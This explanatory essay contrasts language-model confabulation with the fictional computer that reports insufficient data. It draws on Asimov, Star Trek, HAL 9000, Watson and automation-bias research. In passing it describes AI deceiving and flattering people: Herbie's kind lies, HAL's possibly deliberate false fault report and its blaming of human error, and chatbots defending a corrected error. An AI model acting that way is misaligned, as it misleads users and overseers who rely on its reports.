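# Why language models make things up when fiction's computers never did

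## Looking up an answer and predicting one

In science fiction, the infallible-computer trope is the convention that a computer either answers a question correctly or reports that it lacks the data. Writers developed it from the 1940s onward, so it was about eighty years old when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models. When a language model lacks a fact, it often makes one up, such as a specific, well-phrased but false date, court case or book title.

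This mismatch raises several questions that depend on the difference between finding an answer and predicting one. Why did fiction settle on a computer that never invents, and did the real computers of the period give people reason to believe in it? Why does a program that learns from mostly true text produce falsehoods at all? Why have lawyers trusted such programs enough to file citations to cases that do not exist, in some instances after judges had fined others for it? Science fiction may have encouraged that trust, but showing that it did would require evidence. And how far have developers since taught their models to admit ignorance?

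### A machine that looks things up

Suppose a program holds a list of names with a birthday beside each. When someone types in a name, the program searches the list and prints the birthday beside that name, or "no record" if the name isn't there. The program has no step that composes a date, so it cannot print one that nobody entered.

A lookup program can still print a false birthday without warning if a clerk typed the wrong date or two people share a name. But somebody can trace the error to a particular bad entry, and a missing entry never causes one. When a search fails, the program reports "no record", which doesn't require it to assess how much information it has.

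However, the machine can answer only questions for which someone has filed a record. It cannot summarise a letter or explain a joke, and it will fail on a slightly misspelled name unless a programmer has allowed for that.

### A machine that predicts text

A language model is a program that people use to generate text. It is trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word that the program handles as a number. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", the token for "Paris" should get a high probability and the token for "soup" almost none.

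The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and have it predict each token from the ones before. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) gives the scale of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, as 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of data. The pretrained model, called a base model, holds no list of names and birthdays. Anything it has learned about a person is stored in the same parameters that encode grammar and the usual structure of a paragraph.

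To generate text, the program computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it reaches a stopping condition. Pantsar and Fabry explain that ChatGPT can choose at random among the most probable tokens instead of always picking the top one, which gives its prose some of the variety of human writing. A setting called temperature controls the amount of variety, and de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* that higher values also increase the risk of error.

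A base model continues text, so given one exam question, it may well produce the next question instead of an answer. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant using example answers, human ratings of its output and automatic grading. Developers want the assistant to write coherently, get its facts right and avoid harmful material, and they often use this stage to reduce false answers. Post-training can shift the probabilities a long way, but it does not add a list to search, and the assistant still writes its reply one token at a time.

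### One question for both machines

Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI and not a celebrity. When someone asks the lookup machine for his birthday, it prints the date if he is on its list. If he is not, it prints "no record" every time until someone adds him.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), also reports how three chatbots answered a question about the title of his doctoral dissertation without searching the web. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama gave three different titles, with three different universities and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. None gave the right title or the right year, 2001. A handful of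 trials about one man cannot establish how often such errors happen, but each answer was complete and in the proper format, and nothing in it marked it as a guess.

For a language model, "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and it has to compete for probability with 365 dates. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it:

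P(15-06 | question) = P(15 | question) × P(-06 | question, 15)

Suppose a model has learned from its training that a date usually follows a question about a birthday, but knows nothing about this particular person. Say it gives "I don't know" a probability of 10 percent and spreads the other 90 percent evenly over the days of the year. Each date then has a probability of about a quarter of one percent, so "I don't know" is about forty times as likely as any single date. A program that samples from these probabilities will still print a date nine times in ten.

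Always picking the most likely token may not help either. If the model writes the day digit by digit, 120 of the 365 dates begin with a 1, because the 10th to the 19th of every month do. That gives the digit 1 a probability of nearly 30 percent as the first token, against 10 percent for the "I" of "I don't know". The model picks the 1, and then only the rest of a date makes sense. Real models do not spread their probabilities this evenly, and the 10 percent is only an illustration, but the model compares tokens in the same way whatever the figures are.

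Developers can make "I don't know" more likely than that 10 percent, but it is difficult to do so for exactly the people whose birthdays the model hasn't learned. Training text contains admissions of ignorance, and Kalai and colleagues include "I don't know Zdan's birthday" among their examples of valid sentences. But such a sentence records what its writer didn't know, so it is a poor guide to which birthdays the model has learned. A language model has to learn in training when to say "I don't know", while a lookup machine can say it whenever a search fails.

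It is easy to build a language model that never errs, and the same paper describes two. One outputs "I don't know" whatever the input. The other reproduces passages from an error-free training text, much as the lookup machine does. Both are useless as models of language in general, and the paper argues on statistical grounds that we should expect some errors from a base model that models language well.

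An abstention is a reply that declines to state a fact, such as "I don't know". It is the real counterpart of the fictional computer's "insufficient data". OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the paper, sorts replies to a question with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being accurate.

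A confabulation is a plausible false statement that a model produces without any intent to deceive. A made-up birthday is the simplest case, while a made-up reference to an article has more parts. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (Cao, 2025) describes how a chatbot assembles such a reference from a likely title, a name that would probably go with it, a journal that might have published such an article, and a string in the form of a DOI, the identifier that publishers give to articles. Each part is probable given the others, but the process of picking tokens doesn't include checking whether the article exists.

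Bernecker's (2017) philosophy paper *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* divides memory errors into omissions, which are cases of forgetting, and commissions, which are false memories. By analogy, a gap in the lookup machine's list leads to an omission, while a gap in what a language model has absorbed often leads to a commission.

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

These errors are usually called "hallucinations". In generative modelling, the word was originally positive. According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, it first described programs that sharpened low-resolution pictures of faces by adding detail the pictures did not contain. With language models, it came to mean false or unfounded output. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* mentions that the Cambridge Dictionary later chose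 it as word of the year.

Clinicians and philosophers have objected to the word "hallucination". In psychiatry a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that language models have no sensory experiences to be mistaken about. Pantsar and Fabry add that producing language is a kind of action, so a term for a fault of perception is in the wrong category. Kalai and colleagues keep the word but grant that the error differs fundamentally from the human experience. Cao objects that "hallucination" implies a malfunction. A chatbot that makes up a citation is going beyond its training data in a plausible direction, as it does when it writes a new poem.

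Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", a term that goes back to Korsakoff's work on amnesic patients. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* credits Bonhoeffer with distinguishing, in 1901, a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage and who answers questions about his life sincerely but often wrongly. He correctly says that he is married and has four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months instead of thirty years. Asked how he came to have four children in that time, he says they are adopted, which they are not.

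The resemblance to a chatbot that defends an invented reference is clear, but de Boer and colleagues limit it to behaviour. A language model has no personal past to misremember, and the mechanisms are quite different. The researchers also prefer "confabulation" for text, but find "hallucination" more fitting for speech-recognition programs, which sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke.

There are reasonable objections to the word "confabulation." Pantsar and Fabry argue that researchers disagree about what it means even in humans, and that a confabulating patient is trying to make sense of his own life, which a chatbot is not. The word may also suggest that a special process produces the false answers, when the same token selection produces the true ones. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* partly answers this last objection by arguing that in people, too, the same confabulatory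 process can produce true or false results.

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the term "bullshit" in 2024, in Harry Frankfurt's sense. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt holds that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter need not do either. The bullshitter misrepresents "his enterprise" by passing for someone who is trying to tell the truth when he does not care whether he does. As Pantsar and Fabry summarise the proposal, "hard" bullshit involves an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, "soft" bullshit does not, and ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt was describing agents and a language model is not one. The soft version weakens that objection because it requires no intention. But if indifference to truth makes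 output bullshit, then the correct answers are bullshit too, and a comparison with the computers of fiction needs a word for the false ones.

From here on, this report uses "confabulation" for what most papers and court rulings call "hallucination". The word means filling a gap with something plausible, and it doesn't imply that a model perceives, deceives, remembers or believes anything. Some researchers use it more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits it to wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the random picking. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. This definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently because they were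 in its training text. DeepSeek's three birthdays would fit it, but an invented court case usually reaches a judge as a single output, and nobody in the courtroom sees what a second run would have produced, so the wider sense is more practical.

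## 1941 to the 1980s: how fiction built the computer that never invents

### The same reply for ten trillion years

Isaac Asimov's 1956 story *The Last Question* probably has the best-known wording of a fictional computer's admission of ignorance. In 2061, two technicians make a bet about whether humanity can ever reverse entropy, the gradual running-down of the universe. They ask Multivac, a giant computer, which replies by teletype, "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER".

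People ask the question five more times in the story, and each time a more advanced descendant of Multivac gives almost the same reply. A father asks on the family spaceship because his daughters are crying about the stars going out. An official asks while discussing a report on overcrowding in the galaxy with a colleague. Later a mind roaming space without its body asks, then all of humanity merged into one mind, and finally, after ten trillion years, the last human mind before it fuses with the computer. From the fourth asking on, the reply includes the words "as yet".

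The computer answers other questions without trouble. When one of the roaming minds asks which galaxy humanity came from, the computer shows him. When his companion asks about humanity's original star, it replies that the star exploded and is now a white dwarf. It also answers when the first mind asks whether the people there died. But when he asks how to keep the stars from dying, it gives the formula about insufficient data. The computer can always tell the questions it can answer from those it can't. This is the difficult part for a language model, and Asimov never explains how his computer does it.

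The only false answer in the story comes from Jerrodd, the father, who has the ship's computer print its reply, tells his daughters that the machine will take care of everything when the time comes, and destroys the strip. The official's colleague makes a subtler mistake. He is sure that nobody can reverse entropy, and when the computer reports that it lacks data, he says "See!" as if it had answered no. In 2061, one of the two technicians had read the same reply correctly and called off the bet.

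By the end of the story, no people are left and the computer has collected every fact there is, but it can't answer until it has combined those facts in every possible way. Then it works out how to reverse entropy and, with nobody to tell, does it. Its rule for answering is so strict that it never offers an estimate or gives odds in ten trillion years, and nobody can tell from its replies how close it is to a solution. A human adviser who followed the same rule would be accurate but not very helpful.

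### An election, a starship and HAL

Asimov had used Multivac the year before in "Franchise" (1955), where it decides American elections. It holds billions of facts about the country but lacks data on the current mood of the people. So it selects one ordinary citizen, Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, who answers questions on subjects like the price of eggs while instruments record his bodily reactions. Multivac calculates the winner from his answers and reactions. A careful machine should seek more data when it has a gap, as Multivac does, but a pollster would call a result based on one person a guess. The characters accept it anyway, and there is no actual vote to compare it with.

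In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), machines in people's homes answer questions from a shared store of information. A manufacturing accident leads one of them to start answering any question, including how to get away with murder, and the answers cause havoc because they are correct.

Majel Barrett voiced the ship's computer in the original *Star Trek* television series of the 1960s. *Computer voice*, an entry in the fan-written encyclopedia Memory Alpha, describes her delivery as very rhythmic and mechanical. In the later series she made the computer sound much more like an ordinary woman. WavSource's *Computer Voices and Themes*, a collection of sound clips, includes an exchange from the episode "The Menagerie" in which Captain Kirk orders the computer to override all contrary instructions and it replies "Unable to comply." In the same episode, Kirk suggests that somebody has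 deliberately changed the ship's record tapes, since a computer expert could put anything on them. Nobody raises the possibility that the computer made something up.

Two researchers at the University of Toronto later studied how characters talk to this computer. Benett Axtell, supervised by Cosmin Munteanu, read 69,355 lines of dialogue in transcripts of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which aired from 1987 to 1994. According to *Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, a University of Toronto news article about the project, she found 1,372 exchanges between characters and the ship's computers, including those that run the lifts and make the drinks. She sorted them into seven categories: commands, questions, statements, passwords, wake-up words, comments and conversation. Some 95 percent of the interactions were brief and functional, such as a character stepping into a lift and saying "Deck Five" without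 "please".

Axtell and Munteanu wanted to compare the show with voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, not to test whether the fictional computer was truthful. Their conference paper, *Tea, Earl Grey, Hot* (2021), reports that the computer often gives no spoken response. TidyTuesday's *Star Trek commands* (2021), which shares the data for practice in data analysis, has a column for requests that the computer completed without speaking. In those cases the lift moves or the tea appears, so silence means the request succeeded.

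Another column records, as a yes or no, whether an exchange resulted in an error. It doesn't show whether the computer lacked a fact, lacked permission or misunderstood the speaker. To find out how often the Enterprise computer admitted ignorance, someone would have to read the dialogue of the exchanges marked as errors.

In *The Librarian, The Computer, The Android, and Big Data*, Nomura and Dombrowski (2023) ran a script over 774 *Star Trek* novels published between 1967 and 2022 and found 1,707 places where a character addresses a computer as "Computer". Occasionally the computer doesn't answer, which is a sign of damage, a malfunction or perhaps a loss of command privileges.

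The same search showed that characters tell the computer to locate people, display images and run programs. They ask it "what", "how" and "where", but rarely "who" or "why". They take those questions to Data, an android crew member, and also discuss hypothetical cases with him. Because they seldom ask the computer "why", it has few chances to give a wrong interpretation.

Characters do give the ship's computer one open-ended order, to "analyze" something. Nomura and Dombrowski point out that a human analyst would first have to settle the purpose, then choose a method and adjust its settings, and that each choice affects the result. The computer makes these choices alone, and the crew is satisfied. It doesn't explain its methods, so any bias in them would stay largely hidden.

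Fictional computers sometimes refuse for reasons other than ignorance. In *Computer recalcitrance on Star Trek*, Anderson describes an episode in which a computer will not obey an agent from the future until he proves his identity, because it is checking whether he has the authority to give orders. Kirk's "Unable to comply" likewise concerns control of the ship. These machines refuse openly, as Multivac does, but only Multivac gives missing facts as the reason.

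In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick filmed and Arthur C. Clarke wrote as a novel, the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on a long mission and talks with the crew in a calm, pleasant voice. Early in the film, it tells a television interviewer that it is infallible and that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake or distorted information.

### Four parts of the trope

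The infallible computer of the trope has a complete store of facts, reasons validly, explicitly refuses when it can't answer, and speaks in a flat voice. Few fictional computers fit this description completely. HAL is too charming to sound flat, and the Enterprise computer lacks facts that the crew spends many episodes finding.

Writers of the 1950s and 1960s had good reason to imagine computers this way. Real computers did arithmetic and stored records, and people programmed them by entering facts and rules. Asimov's technicians feed Multivac data, adjust questions to its needs and translate its answers, much as the operators of real machines did on a smaller scale. Machine learning, which produces a program by fitting it to data, came to dominate the field much later. Walton notes in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* that it puts less emphasis on carefully curated knowledge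 and hand-written rules of inference. If only facts and rules go into a computer, it is natural to expect that more facts and better rules will improve its answers, and that it will report a gap, as the lookup machine does when it prints "no record".

A computer with a complete store of facts saves the writer time, because a character can ask a question and get in one line what might otherwise take a chapter of research. Readers also need a source they can rely on, because they can't independently check facts about an invented world. If the ship's computer sometimes made up a planet's history, the writer would have to supply a second source for everything it told the crew. When a reliable computer has no record of a planet, the audience understands at once that the crew has found something new.

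The stories mostly leave out the people who would have to compile such a store. Nomura and Dombrowski found the word "computer" in 93 percent of the *Star Trek* novels and "librarian" in 5 percent. *Memory Prime* (1988) is one of the few that describe the work. Its librarian technicians are years from finishing a reconstruction of old records scattered over a hundred worlds, and they fear some of the data are lost for good.

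Valid inference lets the characters act on an answer without arguing over whether it is right, so any trouble has to come from the question or from what people do with the reply. Douglas Adams made a joke of this in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began on radio in 1978. The joke depends on an audience that expects a computer to be right. The computer Deep Thought spends seven and a half million years on the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, and announces that the answer is forty-two. It is quite certain, and tells its disappointed listeners that they never really knew what the question was.

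When a fictional computer explicitly refuses to answer, the characters still have something to do, even if it is only to wait. Nomura and Dombrowski describe waiting for the computer to translate an unknown language as a recurring plot point in the *Star Trek* novels. The computer first has to build a database of the language, and until then the crew cannot talk to whoever they have met. In *The Last Question*, missing data delay the answer until the universe has ended. If Multivac had invented a plausible method of reversing entropy in 2061, Asimov would have had to write a different story, about people who tried it.

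The flat voice makes the answer seem unaffected by anyone's mood or interests, but it is the least consistent part of the trope. Multivac uses a teletype, and one of its descendants speaks in a voice that Asimov calls thin and beautiful. But Asimov prints all the replies in capital letters, which have much the same effect on the page as Barrett's mechanical delivery had on television.

### Machines that give false answers

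Fiction also had computers and robots that said false things, including one Asimov wrote fifteen years before *The Last Question*. In "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault lets a robot called Herbie read minds. Asimov's robots may not harm people, and Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm, so he tells everyone what they want to hear. He assures the psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague she secretly loves is in love with her, and tells an ambitious mathematician that the director has resigned and named him as successor.

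Calvin finds Herbie's answer as plausible as a lawyer finds an invented citation. But a confabulation fills a gap in knowledge, and Herbie knows the truth because he has read the colleague's mind. He is lying, though only out of kindness. Calvin finally breaks him by showing him that any answer he gives will hurt someone.

In "Trurl's Machine", a comic tale from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965), the inventor Trurl builds an enormous thinking machine that answers seven when he asks it to add two and two. He cannot repair it. When he and his friend Klapaucius mock the machine, it tears itself loose and chases them to make them agree. Lem uses it to satirise authorities who would rather use force than admit a mistake. The machine's answer is little like a confabulation, because nobody would believe it and it never changes. But like the machine, a chatbot may go on defending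 an error after someone corrects it.

HAL comes closer to inventing something when it reports that the AE-35 unit, a part that keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within three days. An astronaut retrieves the part, and the crew tests it and finds nothing wrong. A computer of the same model on Earth concludes that HAL has made an error, but HAL attributes the discrepancy to human error. HAL's report is specific and technical, and the crew has no reason to doubt it until they test the part, much as a lawyer might have no reason to doubt an invented case until looking it up.

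Whether HAL's report counts as a confabulation depends on why HAL made it, which the film leaves open. The report can be read as a lie meant to cut the ship off from Earth. In Clarke's novel, HAL has orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and the conflict between these orders and its duty to report accurately causes it to make errors it cannot recognise. On that account HAL does not intend to deceive anyone about the AE-35 unit, and its report is close to a confabulation. But the report is also a breakdown with a cause the reader can identify, and HAL's record was clean until then.

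An episode of the 1970s animated *Star Trek* also treats a computer's odd answers as a breakdown. The ship's computer turns evasive and tells the crew that the answer is for it to know and for them to find out. Spock diagnoses a severe dysfunction, even though the computer is only withholding facts and has not invented any.

A language model can produce a falsehood without a motive like Herbie's or a breakdown like HAL's. The closest parallel in fiction to how it works is far older than the computer. In *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), Jonathan Swift describes a professor at the Academy of Lagado who has put all the words of his language on small wooden blocks and mounted them in a large frame. His pupils turn handles to shuffle the blocks, look for a few words in a row that might be part of a sentence, and dictate them to scribes. The professor claims that with this engine an ignorant person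 could write books on philosophy, politics or law. He has matched the proportions of nouns, verbs and other kinds of word to those in real books.

Swift's engine, like a language model, uses statistics about text to generate more text, and nothing in it checks whether the result is true. But its blocks turn up independently of their neighbours, whereas a language model computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it. The engine therefore produces scraps, while a language model produces fluent paragraphs that somebody might believe. Nobody asks the engine questions, so its output is more nonsense than confabulation. Swift was satirising the professor, who expects the engine to produce learning.

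These exceptions show that writers imagined machines producing falsehoods long before chatbots existed. A few famous works cannot show how common such machines were compared with truthful ones. The counts by Axtell and Munteanu and by Nomura and Dombrowski are more systematic, but they cover a single franchise and do not count false answers.

### Machine learning in recent fiction

Fiction writers have been slow to replace the computer of facts and rules with one that learns from data. Walton surveyed mainly short fiction from the previous ten years and found that most authors ignored machine learning and kept asking twentieth-century questions, such as whether a machine can have feelings or will rebel. The latest stories in the survey date from 2023, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, so fiction may have caught up somewhat since.

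Walton finds little about how machine learning works in Hugh Howey's "Machine Learning" (2018), a story about robots that build a space elevator. In one passage the robot narrator does describe data filling it up, mixing and forming patterns. This process is more modern than those in earlier fiction, but its purpose is still to produce a machine that makes no mistakes.

Some stories come closer to real systems. In Holli Mintzer's "Tomorrow is Waiting" (2011), a student accidentally creates a convincing Kermit the Frog for a class assignment, and her teacher can't stump it with questions nobody could have programmed it to answer. The teacher takes this as a sign of sentience, but Walton observes that chatbots trained on large bodies of text typically behave this way. Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) mentions machines that take shortcuts through their training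 data and people who choose not to notice. Walton also singles out several Chinese writers, including Chen Qiufan, whose stories in *AI 2041* (2021) deal with language processing and faked video.

In S.L. Huang's "Murder by Pixel" (2022), a vigilante chatbot called Sylvie harasses its targets online. The journalist who narrates the story explains Sylvie with the saying "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a program fed bad data will reflect it. Walton considers this true but incomplete, and therefore misleading, because a model may also magnify, filter or extrapolate from its data. Of these, extrapolation is the one that matters for confabulation, as the invented birthdays showed.

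Jeff Hewitt's "The Big Four vs. ORWELL" (2023) is about a language model, which the story playfully calls a "language learning model". ORWELL has a "lossless lexicon" containing the complete text of every written work made available to it. Walton notes that real language models generally do not contain their training texts in this form, and that developers usually treat word-for-word reproduction as a fault or a security risk. Hewitt is free to give an imaginary machine any memory he likes, but Walton objects that this one matches what many readers already wrongly believe about real models, so the story is unlikely to make them reconsider.

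## 1945 to 2021: how real computers earned a reputation for accuracy

### Giant brains

People who never read science fiction could still get the idea of a brilliant, accurate computer from newspapers. In February 1946 the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and the press was soon writing about "giant brains". Edmund Berkeley used the phrase in the title of a popular 1949 book. C. Dianne Martin argues in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993) that exaggerated press coverage in these years helped give Americans the false idea that computers think.

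*Imagining the Thinking Machine*, a study of articles in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, finds that leading researchers made the same claims as reporters. In the business press, Burck's *Will the computer outwit man* (*Fortune*, 1964) also describes the computer as the first invention to show something of what people call intelligence.

The machines also had public successes. On election night in 1952, the television network CBS used a UNIVAC computer to forecast the presidential result from early returns. Polls had suggested a close race, but the program forecast a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower, with 438 electoral votes. The people running it didn't believe this and adjusted the program until it gave a closer result, which CBS broadcast. Eisenhower won 442 electoral votes, and later that night a spokesman for the manufacturer admitted on air that they should have believed the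 machine. Viewers had seen experts overrule a computer and turn out to be wrong, although one good forecast proves little about a method.

Not everyone welcomed such machines. In a Penn State article, the researcher Yood suggests that the "giant brain" image may have been the main reason businesses were slow to make full use of computers. In one 1950s cartoon, a boss tells an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that.

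Robert Lee surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 1963 and published the results in 1970. He found two sets of attitudes, one toward the computer as a beneficial tool and the other toward it as an "awesome thinking machine" that might outdo people. The two were largely independent, so the same person could hold both, although the abstract of *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, a later Australian study, presents them as alternatives. The Australians were more worried about losing their jobs and about the control computers might have over their lives.

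Neither of Lee's attitudes is quite a belief in accuracy, since a person can be in awe of a machine and still expect it to make mistakes. Ahl's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976), in the magazine *Creative Computing*, comes closer. It found that a quarter of the adults and 31 percent of the young people surveyed thought computers were beyond the understanding of the typical person. It also reported that many people had "the wrong notion" about whether machines or people cause computer mistakes. That wording suggests there was a right answer, presumably that people cause them.

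### Garbage in, garbage out

By 1957, programmers already had a saying to this effect, "garbage in, garbage out". The idea is much older. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, recalled being asked twice whether his machine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures. He could not understand the confusion behind such a question. The saying is a sensible warning against trusting a figure just because a computer printed it.

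But the saying covers only one source of error. People who rely on it suspect the data, and whoever entered them, when a result is wrong, and assume that everything between input and output works. That includes the program, which is written by people and usually has faults. Suppose a shop till's software records a sale twice whenever the network connection drops. The cashier typed the right price and the machine added correctly, but the day's total is wrong.

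A related idea is that a computer can do only what someone tells it to do. An article in Creative Computing (1977) calls this "the stupid computer myth" and traces it to the 1840s and Babbage's machine. The article argues that the myth discourages people from trying to build intelligent programs. But the myth also supports trust in a computer's output, because a machine that can only follow instructions seems unable to make anything up.

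### When a search finds nothing

From the 1970s on, most people's dealings with computers involved stored records, such as bank balances, airline bookings and library catalogues. The programs that searched these records worked like the lookup machine with its list of birthdays, so a librarian who searched for a title that wasn't in the catalogue saw a message like "no records found".

A web search engine works in much the same way. A program called a crawler follows links and copies pages in advance. The search company uses the copies to build an index, which lists the pages containing each word. Suppose "walrus" appears on pages 4, 9 and 31, and "umbrella" on pages 2 and 17. If someone searches for both words, the engine looks for page numbers that are on both lists and finds none. Modern search engines usually then correct the spelling, add synonyms or drop a word to find loosely related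 results. But each ordinary result still points to a page that the crawler fetched.

A record retrieved from a database could be wrong, but it almost always existed. Lawyers have had searchable databases of judgments, such as Lexis and Westlaw, since the 1970s. A lawyer who enters a citation gets either the text of the case or a message that nothing matches, so there is no reason to check whether a case on the screen is real. Decades of these searches probably got lawyers into the habit of not checking, although this is inferred from how the systems work, not measured.

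There were odd exceptions. In 2017 Anne-Wil Harzing, a management scholar, described how hundreds of papers had cited "The art of writing a scientific article", which doesn't exist. The publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one, and it had ended up in their papers. Citation databases then counted it like any other, so the computers were repeating something a person had invented.

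### Watson's threshold

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Players press a buzzer for the right to answer, and a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. If a clue is worth $1,000 and a player has a probability p of being right, the expected gain from buzzing is

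1,000 × p − 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000 × (2p − 1)

Answering a Jeopardy! clue wins money on average only if the chance of being right is above one half, while staying silent costs nothing. A machine that guessed at every clue would lose money on average on the hard ones, so IBM's engineers had to give Watson a way to estimate how likely it was to be right.

For each clue, Watson searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts and listed candidate answers, often hundreds. Its scoring programs then rated each candidate on evidence such as whether it was the right type of thing, whether the dates fitted and whether passages about it resembled the clue. Finally, Watson combined the scores into one estimated probability that the candidate was right, using a method the engineers had fitted to old clues with known answers. It buzzed only if its best candidate's probability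 was above a threshold, which could change during the game because a player who is far behind has reason to take risks.

In the final round everyone has to answer, so the threshold didn't apply. One clue in the category "U.S. Cities" described a city whose largest airport is named after a hero of the Second World War and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer is Chicago. Watson had bet only $947, and it answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks, with a confidence of about 14 percent.

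Watson probably came closer to the trope than any other famous real machine, because it could decline to answer when its evidence was weak. It also estimated the chance that each answer was right, which the computer in *The Last Question* never did. Because it took its candidate answers from documents, even its bad mistakes were usually the names of real things.

### The Star Trek computer as a product goal

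Some companies set out to build the *Star Trek* computer. Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search engine, told *Slate* in 2013 that it was the ideal Google was aiming for. In 2011, the press had reported that Google was working on a voice assistant code-named "Majel", after Majel Barrett. Amazon's executives said the *Star Trek* computer also inspired Alexa, the voice assistant Amazon released in late 2014. Since 2017, owners have been able to set their devices to respond to "Computer" instead of "Alexa".

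These companies mainly wanted to copy the way people talk to the computer in *Star Trek*, asking a question aloud and hearing a single answer instead of getting a page of links. But without the links, it is harder to see where an answer comes from. In 2017, journalists asked a Google Home speaker whether Barack Obama was planning a coup, and it read out a conspiracy website's claim that he might be. The speaker had not invented the claim, but it used the same even voice for it as for the weather. When Alexa had no answer, it generally said that it didn't know. These speakers therefore still mostly followed the fictional rule, although web pages are much less reliable sources than a starship's library.

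The executives' remarks are good evidence that fiction influenced the designers of these products, but much weaker evidence about why customers trusted the products.

### Following a machine that can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. *Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared the errors people made in a simulated flight task with and without a computer's advice. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in detail.

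In that experiment, 80 students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and the map were always accurate.

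The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events that required a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or about 41 percent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. In six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed this bad advice an average of 3.92 times, or about 65 percent of the time. Only one student never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it every time.

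The students' own estimates suggest that they didn't trust the aid blindly. It was right 94 percent of the time, but on average they put its reliability at only 81 or 82 percent. They still followed it against instruments that they knew to be accurate, perhaps because they were too busy with the joystick to check. People can act on a machine's output without thinking it infallible, so reputation and fiction may explain only part of the students' behaviour.

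Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the NASA report that is true only of the events where the aid failed.

Professional pilots make such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that holding them accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, which is close to confabulation in the original, human sense.

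In 2008 S. Shyam Sundar, who studies communication, described a "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that a machine's output is accurate and objective because no person with opinions or interests has interfered with it. In 2019 he and Jinyoung Kim published an experiment in which 160 people arranged travel by chatting with an agent that the researchers presented as either a human or a machine. Those who held the heuristic strongly were more willing to give their credit card number to the machine than to the human. The experiment did not establish whether their belief came from films, years of correct bank statements or something else.

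### The computer as a witness

In England and Wales, the assumption that computers work correctly became a rule of evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required anyone who relied on a computer document in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. They also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so in 1999.

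From 2000, the criminal courts instead presumed that a computer had been working correctly at the relevant time. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The prosecution then has to prove that it worked. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), Parliament had repealed the equivalent civil provision in 1995, and no presumption took its place.

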